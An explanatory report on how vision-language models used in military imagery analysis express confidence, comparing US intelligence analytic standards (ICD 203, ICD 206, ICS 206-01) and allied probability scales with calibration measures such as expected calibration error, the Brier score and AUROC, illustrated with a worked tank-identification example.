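# Calibration and uncertainty reporting for vision-language models in military imagery analysis

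## Imagery analysis, vision-language models and the meanings of confidence

Imagery analysis means drawing conclusions about objects and activity from pictures and video collected by satellites, aircraft and drones. Armed forces and intelligence agencies rely on it to count tanks, watch ports, follow construction and choose targets. For decades people did nearly all of it by eye, but software now does part of it. One recent kind of software, the vision-language model, takes an image and a question and answers in ordinary sentences.

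Readers need to know how far to trust a model's description of an image. US analysts must follow written rules when they say a vehicle is "probably" a tank, but no public rule sets out how a model should report the same doubt. One difficulty is that engineers and intelligence analysts use the word "confidence" for different things. The other is calibration, which is whether stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true.

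### From satellite to report

Suppose a commander wants to know whether armored vehicles have arrived at a garrison. *Geospatial Intelligence and National Security*, an entry in the UCGIS university consortium's reference work, lists five steps for getting an answer: tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. In tasking, staff turn the question into an order for a particular sensor to photograph a particular place. In collection, the sensor takes the picture. Processing turns the raw sensor data into an image that a person or a program can use. In exploitation, someone examines the image and records what is there, and dissemination delivers the result to the commander.

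Analysts first examine imagery to answer urgent questions, within 24 hours or, for live video, almost immediately. A fuller report, which draws on repeated passes and other kinds of intelligence, takes a day to a week. Long studies of a site have no deadline.

An image might show fourteen dark rectangles beside a shed. Somebody has to decide that they are vehicles and not shipping containers, then that they are tanks, then perhaps that they are T-72s, a Soviet-designed model. The commander wants a further conclusion, which might be that a tank battalion has returned from an exercise. That conclusion depends on what the analyst knows about the unit, the time of year and last month's images, because the picture itself doesn't show it.

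A model can take over any of these judgments. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) reports that US analysts still mostly scan images and identify objects by hand. She is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which manages most US imagery analysis. Where software does help, it often searches the imagery first, covering far more than people could open, and points analysts to the parts worth a look. A model used this way makes a judgment even when it marks nothing, because no one may ever see an unmarked image.

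Vision-language models can also run on the satellite itself. The YAM-9 satellite carries a small one, Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, and describes its own pictures in orbit, whereas satellites usually send down large batches of pictures for people and algorithms to sort (Nield, *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*, 2026). Operators redirect YAM-9 by uploading a new plain-language prompt, while earlier satellites needed new software. In tests on the ground, the system sorted 7,960 images into broad categories such as beach, mountain and residential area, and got 88.2 percent right. That leaves roughly 940 wrong answers, which can't be identified from the average alone. At the time of Nield's article, YAM-9 had made only two live captures in orbit, and the test categories were much broader than those needed to tell one tank from another.

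### From an object to a T-72

Military researchers have long divided naming an object into levels. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005), a report from the US Army's night-vision laboratory, defines four. Detection means an observer sees something that may matter and takes a closer look, for instance by zooming in. Classification puts the object in a broad class, such as tracked vehicle or wheeled vehicle. Recognition names the category within the class, such as tank, personnel carrier or artillery. Identification names the model, such as T-80 or the American M1A2. Each level is harder than the one before, and the levels nest, so that every T-72 is a tank and every tank is a tracked vehicle.

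Each step is harder because the differences that matter get smaller. A tank's whole outline differs from a truck's, but two tanks may differ only in the fittings on their turrets. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) reviews attempts to quantify this, starting with an experiment Johnson published in 1958. Johnson moved military targets away from observers until they could barely do each task, then placed a pattern of bars in the same field of view and measured the finest bars they could still make out at that distance. This gave the number of "cycles" (a cycle is one bar plus one gap) that must fit across the target's narrow side for observers to succeed half the time. The last column below applies those counts to a tank about 3.5 meters wide.

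| Task | What the observer can tell | Cycles needed | Width of one cycle on the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A military vehicle is there | 1.0 | 3.5 m |
| Recognition | It is a tank, personnel carrier or truck | 4.0 | 0.9 m |
| Identification | Which model it is | 6.4 | 0.55 m |

A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for judging a target. To reach 90 percent, observers need 1.75 times as many cycles on one version of the curve and 3.56 times as many on another, so each cycle can cover only 15 to 31 centimeters of our tank.

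Johnson's observers also had an easier view than a satellite does. Leachtenauer points out that people can name a vehicle seen from the side largely by its outline, but from straight above they need the detail inside the outline. In one study of overhead views, tanks needed about 30 scan lines, or very roughly 15 cycles, though the study measured where performance levels off, not the 50 percent mark. Size alone was a poor guide to how much detail observers needed. Among 16 fighter and attack aircraft, they could name some when the smallest visible detail was 16 feet across, but needed detail of 2 feet to name all but two. The detail needed depended on how large the distinguishing feature was and which other aircraft shared it.

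Rules of thumb from satellite work support the same conclusion. Pike's *Resolution Comparison* (1997) rates 1-meter imagery as good enough to recognize vehicles but not to identify them, 50-centimeter imagery as marginal and 25-centimeter imagery as acceptable. *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reproduces the scale US analysts use to grade images by the tasks each one can support. The scale places naming tracked vehicles by general type at level 4 (resolutions of 1.2 to 2.5 meters), and telling a real tank from a three-dimensional decoy only at level 7 (20 to 40 centimeters). These sources don't all measure resolution the same way, so their figures agree only loosely.

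The level a report must reach depends on its use. Pierson observes that analysts often need to know only whether an object is a tank or a truck, while targeting requires telling a T-72 from a T-90, a later Russian model. Pierson adds that a mistake in targeting has operational and legal consequences and can escalate a conflict. Self and colleagues note that none of their four levels confirms which side a vehicle belongs to. Correctly identifying a T-72, for example, does not show whether it belongs to Russia or Ukraine, because both field them.

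Because these categories are nested, a vehicle cannot be more likely to be a T-72 than to be a tank. An analyst might put 95 percent on "vehicle," 85 on "tank" and 50 on "T-72" for the same dark rectangle, so a single figure means little until the reader knows which claim it belongs to. The word "detection" is also ambiguous. In Johnson's experiment it meant that a military vehicle was there, whereas Self and colleagues say it implies only that somebody looked again.

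### Boxes and sentences

Object detectors, the older kind of vision model, draw a box around each object they find, label it from a list and give the box a score, usually between 0 and 1. The common kind can use only the classes its developers fixed in training, while newer "open-vocabulary" detectors accept class names as typed text. With both kinds, the user can choose a cutoff and ignore detections that score below it. An operator who fears missing a launcher can set the cutoff at 0.25 and accept many false alarms, while one with little time can set it at 0.8. The score is often not a probability, but it is still useful for ranking detections. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026), for example, describes such scores in its full title as a mixture of "scale and semantics."

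The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the standard parts of a vision-language model: an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The usual encoder, as Vo (2026) explains in the introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, cuts the image into small squares, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each into a list of numbers called a visual token. The projector converts those numbers into a form that the language model can process alongside the words of the question. In overhead imagery at 50 centimeters per pixel, a 16-pixel square covers 8 meters of ground, more than the length of a T-72's hull, so one or two visual tokens may have to hold all the detail that distinguishes a T-72 from a T-90.

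The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) describes the same sequence for models running on satellites. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the answer so far is "The vehicle is a T-" and the model gives 0.6 to "72," 0.25 to "90" and the rest to other tokens. The software picks "72," and the reader sees a flat statement that the vehicle is a T-72, without the 0.6 probability.

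A developer with access to the model can recover that number, which is an example of the model's internal confidence. The 0.6 applies only once the answer has begun with "T-". If the model gave that beginning a 0.5 chance, the whole designation had a probability of 0.5 times 0.6, or 0.3. Other wordings that describe the same vehicle, such as "a Soviet-era main battle tank," may share the remaining probability, so the probability of a particular wording is not the same as the probability of a fact about the vehicle.

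The user can also ask the model how confident it is, and the answer is its stated confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) uses a prompt that makes the model write two scores from 0 to 10 after its answer, one for what it perceived in the image and one for its reasoning. Such a score looks like a detector's, but the model generates the digit "9" token by token, the same way it generated "T-72."

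*WasteBench* (Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors with vision-language models on finding waste, including litter in drone images. A vision-language model can write the coordinates of a box into its answer, but in these tests the boxes came without scores. The standard accuracy measure for detectors depends on ranking boxes by score, so it had no meaning for these models. Bekhouche and colleagues had to judge them on the one fixed set of boxes they returned. Without scores, a user also cannot reduce misses by lowering a cutoff. The same problem would arise with tanks, because it comes from the form of the output.

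Most published accounts of military systems concern detectors. Pierson describes object detection as the core function of Project Maven, the best-known US program of this kind. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated agency page, likewise presents Maven as computer vision that finds and labels objects, and describes search and reasoning built on generative AI as future features. We can therefore learn more from field experience about boxes and scores than about written answers.

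### Three meanings of "confidence"

An object detector with "T-72" on its list of classes might give a score of 0.92 to the box around a vehicle. A vision-language model might write, "The vehicle at the north end of the row is a T-72," about the same vehicle and add "confidence: 9 out of 10." Both numbers are model outputs that depend on the model's training and its input, which here is the image and perhaps a question.

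The analyst also has one report that this unit exchanged its T-72s for T-90s last year, and knows that the garrison has put out decoys before. Weighing all the evidence, the analyst judges the chance that the vehicle is a T-72 to be 40 percent. This is a likelihood, a statement about how probable something is in the world.

Analytic confidence describes how well that judgment is supported. Here it is low because there is only one hazy picture, and the report about the T-90s comes from a single source with an unknown track record. ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards, requires US analysts to keep likelihood and analytic confidence separate.

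Likelihood and confidence can change independently. If inspectors had examined hundreds of vehicles at similar garrisons and found that four in ten were T-72s, the likelihood could stay at 40 percent, but the analyst would hold it with much higher confidence. A second picture from the same hazy morning might raise the likelihood to 50 percent while the evidence stayed about as thin as before. The model's 0.92 need not change in either case.

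A report that reads "T-72 (confidence 0.92)" can be misread in two ways. One reader may take the score as a 92 percent chance that the vehicle is a T-72, and another may take it as the high analytic confidence that comes from several good sources. The number alone justifies neither reading. Pierson writes that doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations is limited, and without it each reader has to guess what the score means.

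A score can stand in for a likelihood only if it is well calibrated. Weather forecasting is a clear example. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, and the same match holds for other forecasts, such as 20 percent or 90 percent. If it rains on only half of the 70 percent days, those forecasts are overconfident. A single dry day after a 70 percent forecast doesn't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated. A well-calibrated forecast can also be unhelpful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

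The same test works for the tank. An evaluator can collect every vehicle that a model labeled "T-72" with a score near 0.9, find out what each one was, and check whether about nine in ten were T-72s. Analytic confidence can't be tested this directly, because "low" and "high" don't correspond to any particular rate of success. The forecaster also knows by evening whether it rained, but imagery analysts often don't get such confirmation. The vehicle at the north end of the row, for example, may drive away before anyone learns what it was.

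## What intelligence analytic standards require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the main rules for their analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Two companion documents, ICD 206 and ICS 206-01, cover citations. ICD 203 does not mention AI, but an analyst's report that uses a model's description of an image must still meet the directive.

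### From the Iraq estimate to ICD 203

In October 2002, US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment of the whole intelligence community, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The analysis was flawed, and searches after the 2003 invasion found no such weapons. Today's rules stem partly from that failure, according to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released. The estimate was one of several from those years that used confidence levels without explaining them. After the estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed a reform law in 2004 that requires reviews of whether intelligence products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments."

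ODNI put that requirement into ICD 203 in 2007, but senior readers kept complaining that they couldn't tell probability from confidence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to state the two separately in the most senior products, including the President's Daily Brief. The reissued directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), includes a version of that rule. Later technical amendments made the official who hears analysts' complaints more independent and added annual training. ODNI described no change to the standards themselves.

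A July 2026 copy of *Intelligence Community Directives*, ODNI's official list, still included ICD 203 and carried a notice that the community's policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction." The Federation of American Scientists still dated the directive to January 2015 in its list that month. ODNI no longer updates the web page, so neither list rules out a later revision.

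### The nine standards

Under ICD 203, analysis must be objective, free of political influence, timely and based on all available sources. It must also follow nine "tradecraft" standards, which ask analysts to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain uncertainty;
3. separate intelligence information from assumptions and judgments;
4. analyze alternatives;
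5. show why the analysis matters to its readers;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how judgments have changed or why they haven't;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual information where it helps.

Agencies may adapt the standards to a product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers, so a two-line alert about a convoy need not look like a national estimate. Most of the text on the nine standards describes what analysts "should" do. It uses "must" only for a few rules on how to word uncertainty.

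Two less discussed standards matter for imagery. The accuracy standard discourages analysts from avoiding a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so an analyst who writes "vehicles" when the evidence supports "probably tanks" falls short of it. The standard on visual information calls for analytic content in graphics to meet the other standards too, so a "T-72" label on a satellite image needs the same support as the same claim in a paragraph.

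### Describing a source

Analysts should name the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe what affects their quality. ODNI lists accuracy, completeness, possible deception, the age of the information and the technical details of collection, among other factors. In the garrison example from the previous section, the analyst would give the date of the picture, mention the haze, and add that the unit has put out decoys before. ODNI's term "methodologies" is broad enough to cover an object detector or a vision-language model, although ODNI gives no examples.

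ODNI's ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, was issued the same month as the 2015 text of ICD 203 and sets the format for reporting on sources. Analysts must cite each source in a numbered endnote. When a source's quality bears on a judgment, they must also add a source descriptor, a short account of what makes that source more or less credible. For the garrison, it might read: "Commercial satellite image, taken through haze on the morning of March 3; this unit has used decoys." ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement that describes the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which ones matter most, and where they conflict.

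Analysts have to draw the descriptor for an intelligence source from the source document and explain any substantial change they make to it. An analyst who cites an imagery report therefore depends on what the imagery analyst wrote. If the imagery report doesn't mention haze in the image, later reports probably won't either.

ICD 206 formally applies to product types that agencies place on a central list, but ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for proper sourcing under ICD 206 in all analytic products. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, however, a unit can send out a product without full citations and reissue it with them within 30 days, so a commander may act on the report weeks before the source descriptor arrives.

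### Citing AI output

In December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a more detailed standard for citing public and commercial information and the intelligence analysts derive from it. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. According to Pangea Research, the 2017 version didn't mention AI, while the new one has citation rules for machine learning, computer vision and generative AI. MeriTalk reported that the standard covers both stand-alone open-source reports and products that combine several kinds of intelligence.

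Chris Rasmussen, a senior ODNI adviser, explained in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that the purpose is to let analysts cite the machine inferences, judgments or scores they use, along with how the system determined them. Under Zubic's checklist, *ICS 206–01*, analysts should record the tool's name and version, where its training data came from, its relevant settings, and performance figures such as precision (the share of the objects a model marked that it marked correctly) and recall (the share of the real objects that it found). For a computer vision model, Pangea Research's guide also mentions the confidence threshold the analyst applied.

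A reader would learn much more from these details about the model in general than about any one answer. If a detector has a precision of 90 percent on its test images, that figure is an average over easy and hard cases, so the detector may be less precise on hard cases like the vehicle in the haze.

The standard's sample descriptor for generative AI gives even less detail. Mason reproduces it in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*. It names a platform and quotes the prompt, which requests a formal report on the city of Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. It doesn't give the model version, an accuracy figure or the model's confidence. A reader could repeat the request but couldn't tell from the descriptor how often such answers are wrong.

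Analysts must also keep a record, for at least a year, of any fast-changing source that shaped a product's conclusions. A model's written answer seems to qualify, since the same prompt may produce a different answer after an update.

Pangea Research classes commercial satellite images as commercially available information, so ICS 206-01 would cover a model's reading of one. It is less clear whether the standard also covers a model's reading of a government satellite image, because its title names only public, commercial and open-source material. ODNI has a separate directive on AI, ICD 505. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) recommends amending the analytic standards themselves.

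### Likelihood and confidence

Under ICD 203, analysts should report how likely a major judgment is and how confident they are in the basis for it. They should also explain what causes the uncertainty, such as old information or a gap in coverage, and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the level of uncertainty. They must express likelihood using one of two sets of terms.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
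|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms. A product that mixes the two sets must include a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing.

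Neighboring bands share their edges, so a probability of exactly 80 percent is both "likely" and "very likely." The same overlap occurs at 5, 20, 45, 55 and 95 percent. People rarely estimate finely enough for this to matter, but software that turns numbers into words would need a rule for those cases.

The bands also leave out everything below 1 percent and above 99 percent. This matters little for judgments about a foreign leader's plans, which nobody can make that precisely, but it matters when searching imagery. If each of 1,000 sites has a 0.5 percent chance of hiding a missile launcher, about five will have one on average, yet ICD 203 has no term for a 0.5 percent chance. The nearest term, "almost no chance," starts at 1 percent.

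ODNI prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. "We assess with low confidence that the vehicle is unlikely to be a T-72" breaks this rule. A hurried reader could take "low confidence" as further reducing the odds that the vehicle is a T-72, or as a sign that it might be one after all.

For the 40 percent judgment in the garrison example, an analyst could write: "The vehicle is unlikely to be a T-72. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because we have one hazy image and a single report that the unit changed its tanks." The second sentence gives both the confidence level and the reason for it, so the reader can see that a sharper picture might change the judgment.

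ICD 203 describes likelihood as the chance that an event or development will occur. This fits forecasts better than identifications, because a vehicle in an image already is or isn't a T-72. Still, the required terms apply to "expressions of likelihood or probability" generally, so an analyst who attaches a probability to an identification has to use them.

### British, NATO and imagery terms

Allied scales use similar words for different probability ranges. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment publishes a "probability yardstick" with seven terms: remote chance (up to 5 percent), highly unlikely (10 to 20), unlikely (25 to 35), realistic possibility (40 to 50), likely or probable (55 to 75), highly likely (80 to 90) and almost certain (95 and above). NATO's intelligence doctrine has used five: highly unlikely (below 10 percent), unlikely (10 to 40), even chance (40 to 60),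 likely (60 to 90) and highly likely (above 90). The next table lists each scale's term for the same probability.

| Probability | ICD 203 | UK yardstick | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | very unlikely | no term | highly unlikely |
| 42% | unlikely | realistic possibility | even chance |
| 58% | likely | likely | even chance |
| 85% | very likely | highly likely | likely |
| 92% | very likely | no term | highly likely |

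The British scale leaves gaps between its terms so that no two share an edge, but this means it has no term for 8 or 92 percent. The 42 percent row is the most awkward for a coalition because an American report would call the event "unlikely," while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility," which sounds like a warning. A model's use of "likely" therefore conveys a clear probability only if the reader knows which scale it is using.

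Imagery analysts also tend to put "possible" or "probable" before an identification, as in "probable T-72." "Probable" is an ICD 203 term, so a reader who knows the directive will take it to mean 55 to 80 percent, whether or not the analyst had those figures in mind. "Possible" isn't one of the directive's likelihood terms. It was once a general marker of doubt, and the National Intelligence University paper cites a 1966 article on military-economic estimates in which "possible" and "probable" indicated the degree of confidence. Without a published definition that applies to the product, a reader can infer from "possible T-72" only that the analyst hasn't ruled out a T-72.

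### Information, assumptions and judgments

Readers should be able to distinguish what a source provided from what the analyst concluded. ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions that rest on information, analysis and assumptions. If a judgment depends on an assumption, the analyst should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

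Sherman Kent, a founder of US intelligence analysis, made the same distinction in his 1964 essay "Words of Estimative Probability" with an example from aerial photography. He imagined an officer briefing colleagues on a newly photographed airfield. The airfield's location and runway length were close to plain fact. The statement that it was "almost certainly a military airfield" was a judgment, because the photograph didn't prove it.

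In the garrison example, "fourteen dark rectangles beside a shed" is almost pure information. "Fourteen tanks" is a judgment, and "the tank battalion has returned" is a further judgment that assumes the tanks belong to that battalion. If the battalion has lent its parking area to another unit, that conclusion is wrong even if the count is correct.

Analysts can easily treat another person's judgment as information. For example, an imagery analyst decides that a vehicle is a T-72 and writes it down. A second analyst, working from many kinds of intelligence, then cites the report as evidence that there are T-72s at the garrison. Both may have followed the rules, but the final reader learns of any doubt only if the first analyst recorded it and the second passed it on. A vision-language model adds another judgment at the start of this chain, in a sentence that reads much like a description.

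### Alternatives

The standard on alternatives calls for analysts to identify plausible alternative hypotheses, then assess and compare them systematically. ODNI stresses this where uncertainty is large or where an unlikely event would have serious effects. For each alternative, analysts should discuss points such as its likelihood, its assumptions or its implications for the United States. They should also name indicators, which are observations that would make the alternative more or less likely.

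Suppose the analyst gives the vehicle a 40 percent chance of being a T-72, 35 percent of being a T-90 and 25 percent of being a decoy. "T-72" is the best single answer, but it is still "unlikely" under ICD 203. Reporting only the best answer would omit the 60 percent chance that it is wrong, while reporting only that a T-72 is unlikely would not tell the reader what else the vehicle might be.

Some alternatives also matter more than others. Confusing a T-72 with a T-90 may not matter to someone counting tanks, but confusing a tank with a decoy would, because a row of decoys might mean that the real battalion is somewhere else. Fresh track marks or a vehicle that has moved between two passes would count against the decoy explanation, so those indicators are worth naming. A list of alternative labels alone would not show which ones matter or what evidence would distinguish them.

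### How far the rules reach into military units

ICD 203 applies to the intelligence community as defined in US law, and to any other government bodies added by the President or jointly by the director of national intelligence and a department head. This leaves unclear whether the directive covers a squadron that watches drone video or picks targets. The Department of the Air Force has settled the question in a mandatory manual, *Intelligence Analysis and Targeting Tradecraft / Data Standards* (2021, amended October 2024).

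The manual requires all Air Force "ISR, analysis, and production" to follow the nine standards. ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, so the requirement covers the crews and analysts who handle imagery. The manual adds two Air Force standards, timeliness and customer engagement. It also requires annual training on ICD 203 for everyone who performs intelligence analysis, and requires units to build the standards into the training that qualifies people for missions. These requirements also apply to targeting, because the manual treats targeting intelligence as a type of intelligence analysis.

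The standards apply to imagery readers even when they only describe what an image shows. The manual defines work from a single source, "also called Exploitation," as limited to describing a topic, not evaluating it, but still counts it as intelligence analysis. Even describing an object as a T-72 takes judgment, as in the garrison example.

The manual covers the Air Force and, until the Space Force has its own policy, the Space Force, but not the Army or the Navy. Its requirements apply to people, units and products. An analyst who copies a model's sentence into a report has to make the report meet the standards, but the manual doesn't require the model's output to meet them.

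### Undefined confidence levels

The National Intelligence University paper argues that ICD 203 has been hard to apply because it never defined the confidence levels. Most agencies settled on low, moderate and high but disagreed about how to choose among them. All of them put the most weight on source quality. Some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. In the garrison example, an agency that counts deception would lower its confidence because of the decoys, while another with the same evidence might not. The paper also describes an apparent habit of defaulting to "moderate."

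The 2015 text says that confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. It requires analysts to explain their uncertainty but not to assign a confidence level. A reader who is told that the evidence is one hazy image and one report doesn't need the label "low." However, ODNI has set no thresholds between the levels, so one agency's "moderate" can't be compared with another's.

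More fundamentally, the paper objects that likelihood and confidence aren't fully separable. In one of its examples, analysts say that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen tomorrow but that they have low confidence in this judgment. The paper rightly calls this nonsensical, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. Confidence can vary freely when the likelihood is near the middle of the scale, as in the T-72 judgment, but a likelihood of 97 percent needs a strong basis.

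The paper, which covers information up to April 2019, offers four options: keep the levels and improve the guidance, rebuild them on a firmer basis, replace them, or do nothing. It doesn't recommend one, although it suggests that the problem may lie in the concept and not just the guidance. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a different design, with percentages for its judgments and letters for its confidence in the source material, which kept the two visibly separate. It later dropped the experiment.

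### Too many bands

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. The author says analysts just wrote "likely" or "unlikely", and that debates over "likely" versus "very likely" wasted time. The author argues that no one can forecast human behavior in steps of five percentage points, and proposes replacing the seven categories with four.

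ICD 203's probability bands are coarser than this criticism suggests. "Unlikely" and "likely" each span 25 percentage points, and only the two end bands are narrower than five. Analysts don't have to write a percentage, so one who writes "likely" has used an ICD 203 term, though perhaps without thinking about the range it covers. The complaint that analysts don't use the scale is harder to dismiss, because a scale they ignore doesn't help readers, however well ODNI designed it. Experiments on how people understand such words address the question more directly than one person's recollection.

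Fewer bands would also have a drawback, because judgments at 85 percent and 97 percent could fall in the same band. The first is wrong about one time in seven and the second about one time in 33, and someone deciding whether to strike a vehicle needs to know which applies. The proposed scheme would also give readers new definitions to learn, since "unlikely" would stop at 30 percent instead of 45 and "possible" would mean 30 to 50 percent.

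## How calibration is defined and measured

To check whether a model is right as often as "almost certain" implies, an evaluator needs a set of its past answers, the probability it gave with each, and the truth about each image. Statisticians can compare these in several ways, but no single measure is enough because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

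The weather forecaster's test for calibration, written as a formula, requires that for every probability p the model states,

P(correct | stated p) = p

The left side is the probability that an answer is correct, given that the model stated a probability of p. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that no finite test can check every value of p. Evaluators therefore sort answers into bins with similar stated probabilities and check each bin.

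Suppose a vision-language model has written 1,000 reports on vehicles, and inspectors have since found out what every vehicle was. The numbers are invented.

| Stated probability | Reports | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 500 | 390 | 78% | 18 points |
| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots the model's stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its reports that were correct on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many reports each point represents, so the counts should appear beside it. In this example, the 55 percent point is on the diagonal, the 96 percent point is well below it, and the point farthest from the diagonal covers half of all the reports.

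Under ICD 203, the top group is labeled "almost certain," but its accuracy supports only "likely," two bands lower. A reader who trusts the label expects about 20 errors in those 500 reports and gets 110. The middle group is also overconfident, but its 75 percent confidence and 65 percent accuracy both count as "likely," so the label does not show the error.

Calibration also describes a set of answers rather than a single one. Suppose a model states 80 percent confidence in each of its answers about 400 vehicles and gets 320 right. If half the vehicles were in clear images and half in hazy ones, it might have been right about 95 percent of those in the clear images and 65 percent of those in the hazy ones. The model would then be calibrated over the whole set but overconfident on the hazy images.

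### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the reliability diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of reports in the bin) × |share right − average stated probability|

For the 1,000 reports, the weighted average gap between stated probability and observed accuracy is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. A commander who acts only on "almost certain" reports faces a larger gap of 18 points. Some evaluators also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and is 0.18 here.

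The measured calibration error depends on how the evaluator sets the confidence bins, as Skurikhin, Gopalan and Klein (2023) warn in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Quantification of Deep Learning Models*, a study of satellite and aerial scenes. A wide bin can mix overconfident answers with underconfident ones, and the two errors then cancel.

A forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every morning also gets a perfect ECE if that chance matches how often it rains. Similarly, if the model had attached 69.5 percent confidence, its overall success rate, to all 1,000 answers, its ECE would be zero, but that figure would not help anyone identify the 305 wrong answers.

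Correcting a real model's probabilities can lower its calibration error while making it less accurate. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a published correction method for image classifiers. On a test with 100 categories of photographs, the method cut one measure of calibration error by more than 90 percent, but accuracy fell from 77.5 to 48.3 percent. The original study had reported only the calibration error, and so had presented the method as the best of those it compared.

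### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalizes both faults. For each answer, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A right answer given at 96 percent confidence has a Brier score of 0.04², or 0.0016, and a wrong one has a score of 0.96², or 0.92. Lower is better, and the average over the 1,000 reports is 0.223. A forecaster can't improve the expected score by exaggerating confidence. Answers that are right 78 percent of the time average 0.204 when labeled 96 percent, but only 0.172 when labeled 78 percent.

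The score splits into three parts, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives step by step:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of correct answers in each group, here 0.019. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the overall rate of 69.5 percent, here 0.008. It is larger when the model separates answers that tend to be right from those that tend to be wrong. Uncertainty is q(1 − q), where q is the overall rate, here 0.695 × 0.305, or 0.212. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that a forecaster who always states the base rate also scores q(1 − q).

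The next table compares the model with that constant forecast and with a corrected version of the model that labels the same three groups 78, 65 and 55 percent. It also includes AUROC, a measure of discrimination.

| What the reports state | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96, 75 or 55% | 0.12 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.223 | 0.61 |
| Always 69.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.50 |
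| 78, 65 or 55% | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.204 | 0.61 |

The model scores worse than the constant forecast because its overconfidence hurts its score more than its sorting of cases helps. Its confidence values are still informative, and once they are corrected, the model scores better than the constant forecast.

### AUROC and discrimination

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve," has a simple meaning when evaluators apply it to confidence. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half, a reading that Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, trace to a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil:

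AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer ranks higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each of the 695 right reports with each of the 305 wrong ones makes 211,975 pairs. The right report ranks higher in 93,600 pairs and ties in 73,275. Counting each tie as half gives an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.61. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right report ranks above every wrong one.

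AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities. If the model divided each one by ten, its AUROC would stay at 0.61 but its calibration would become very poor. An evaluator therefore needs both kinds of measure. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a small model that stated a confidence of about 0.9 for nearly every clean image and was right 99 times in 100. It looked well calibrated, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49. That AUROC is fragile because it rests on a single wrong answer, but a confidence score that hardly ever changes can't flag errors anyway.

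### Why rare objects produce false alarms

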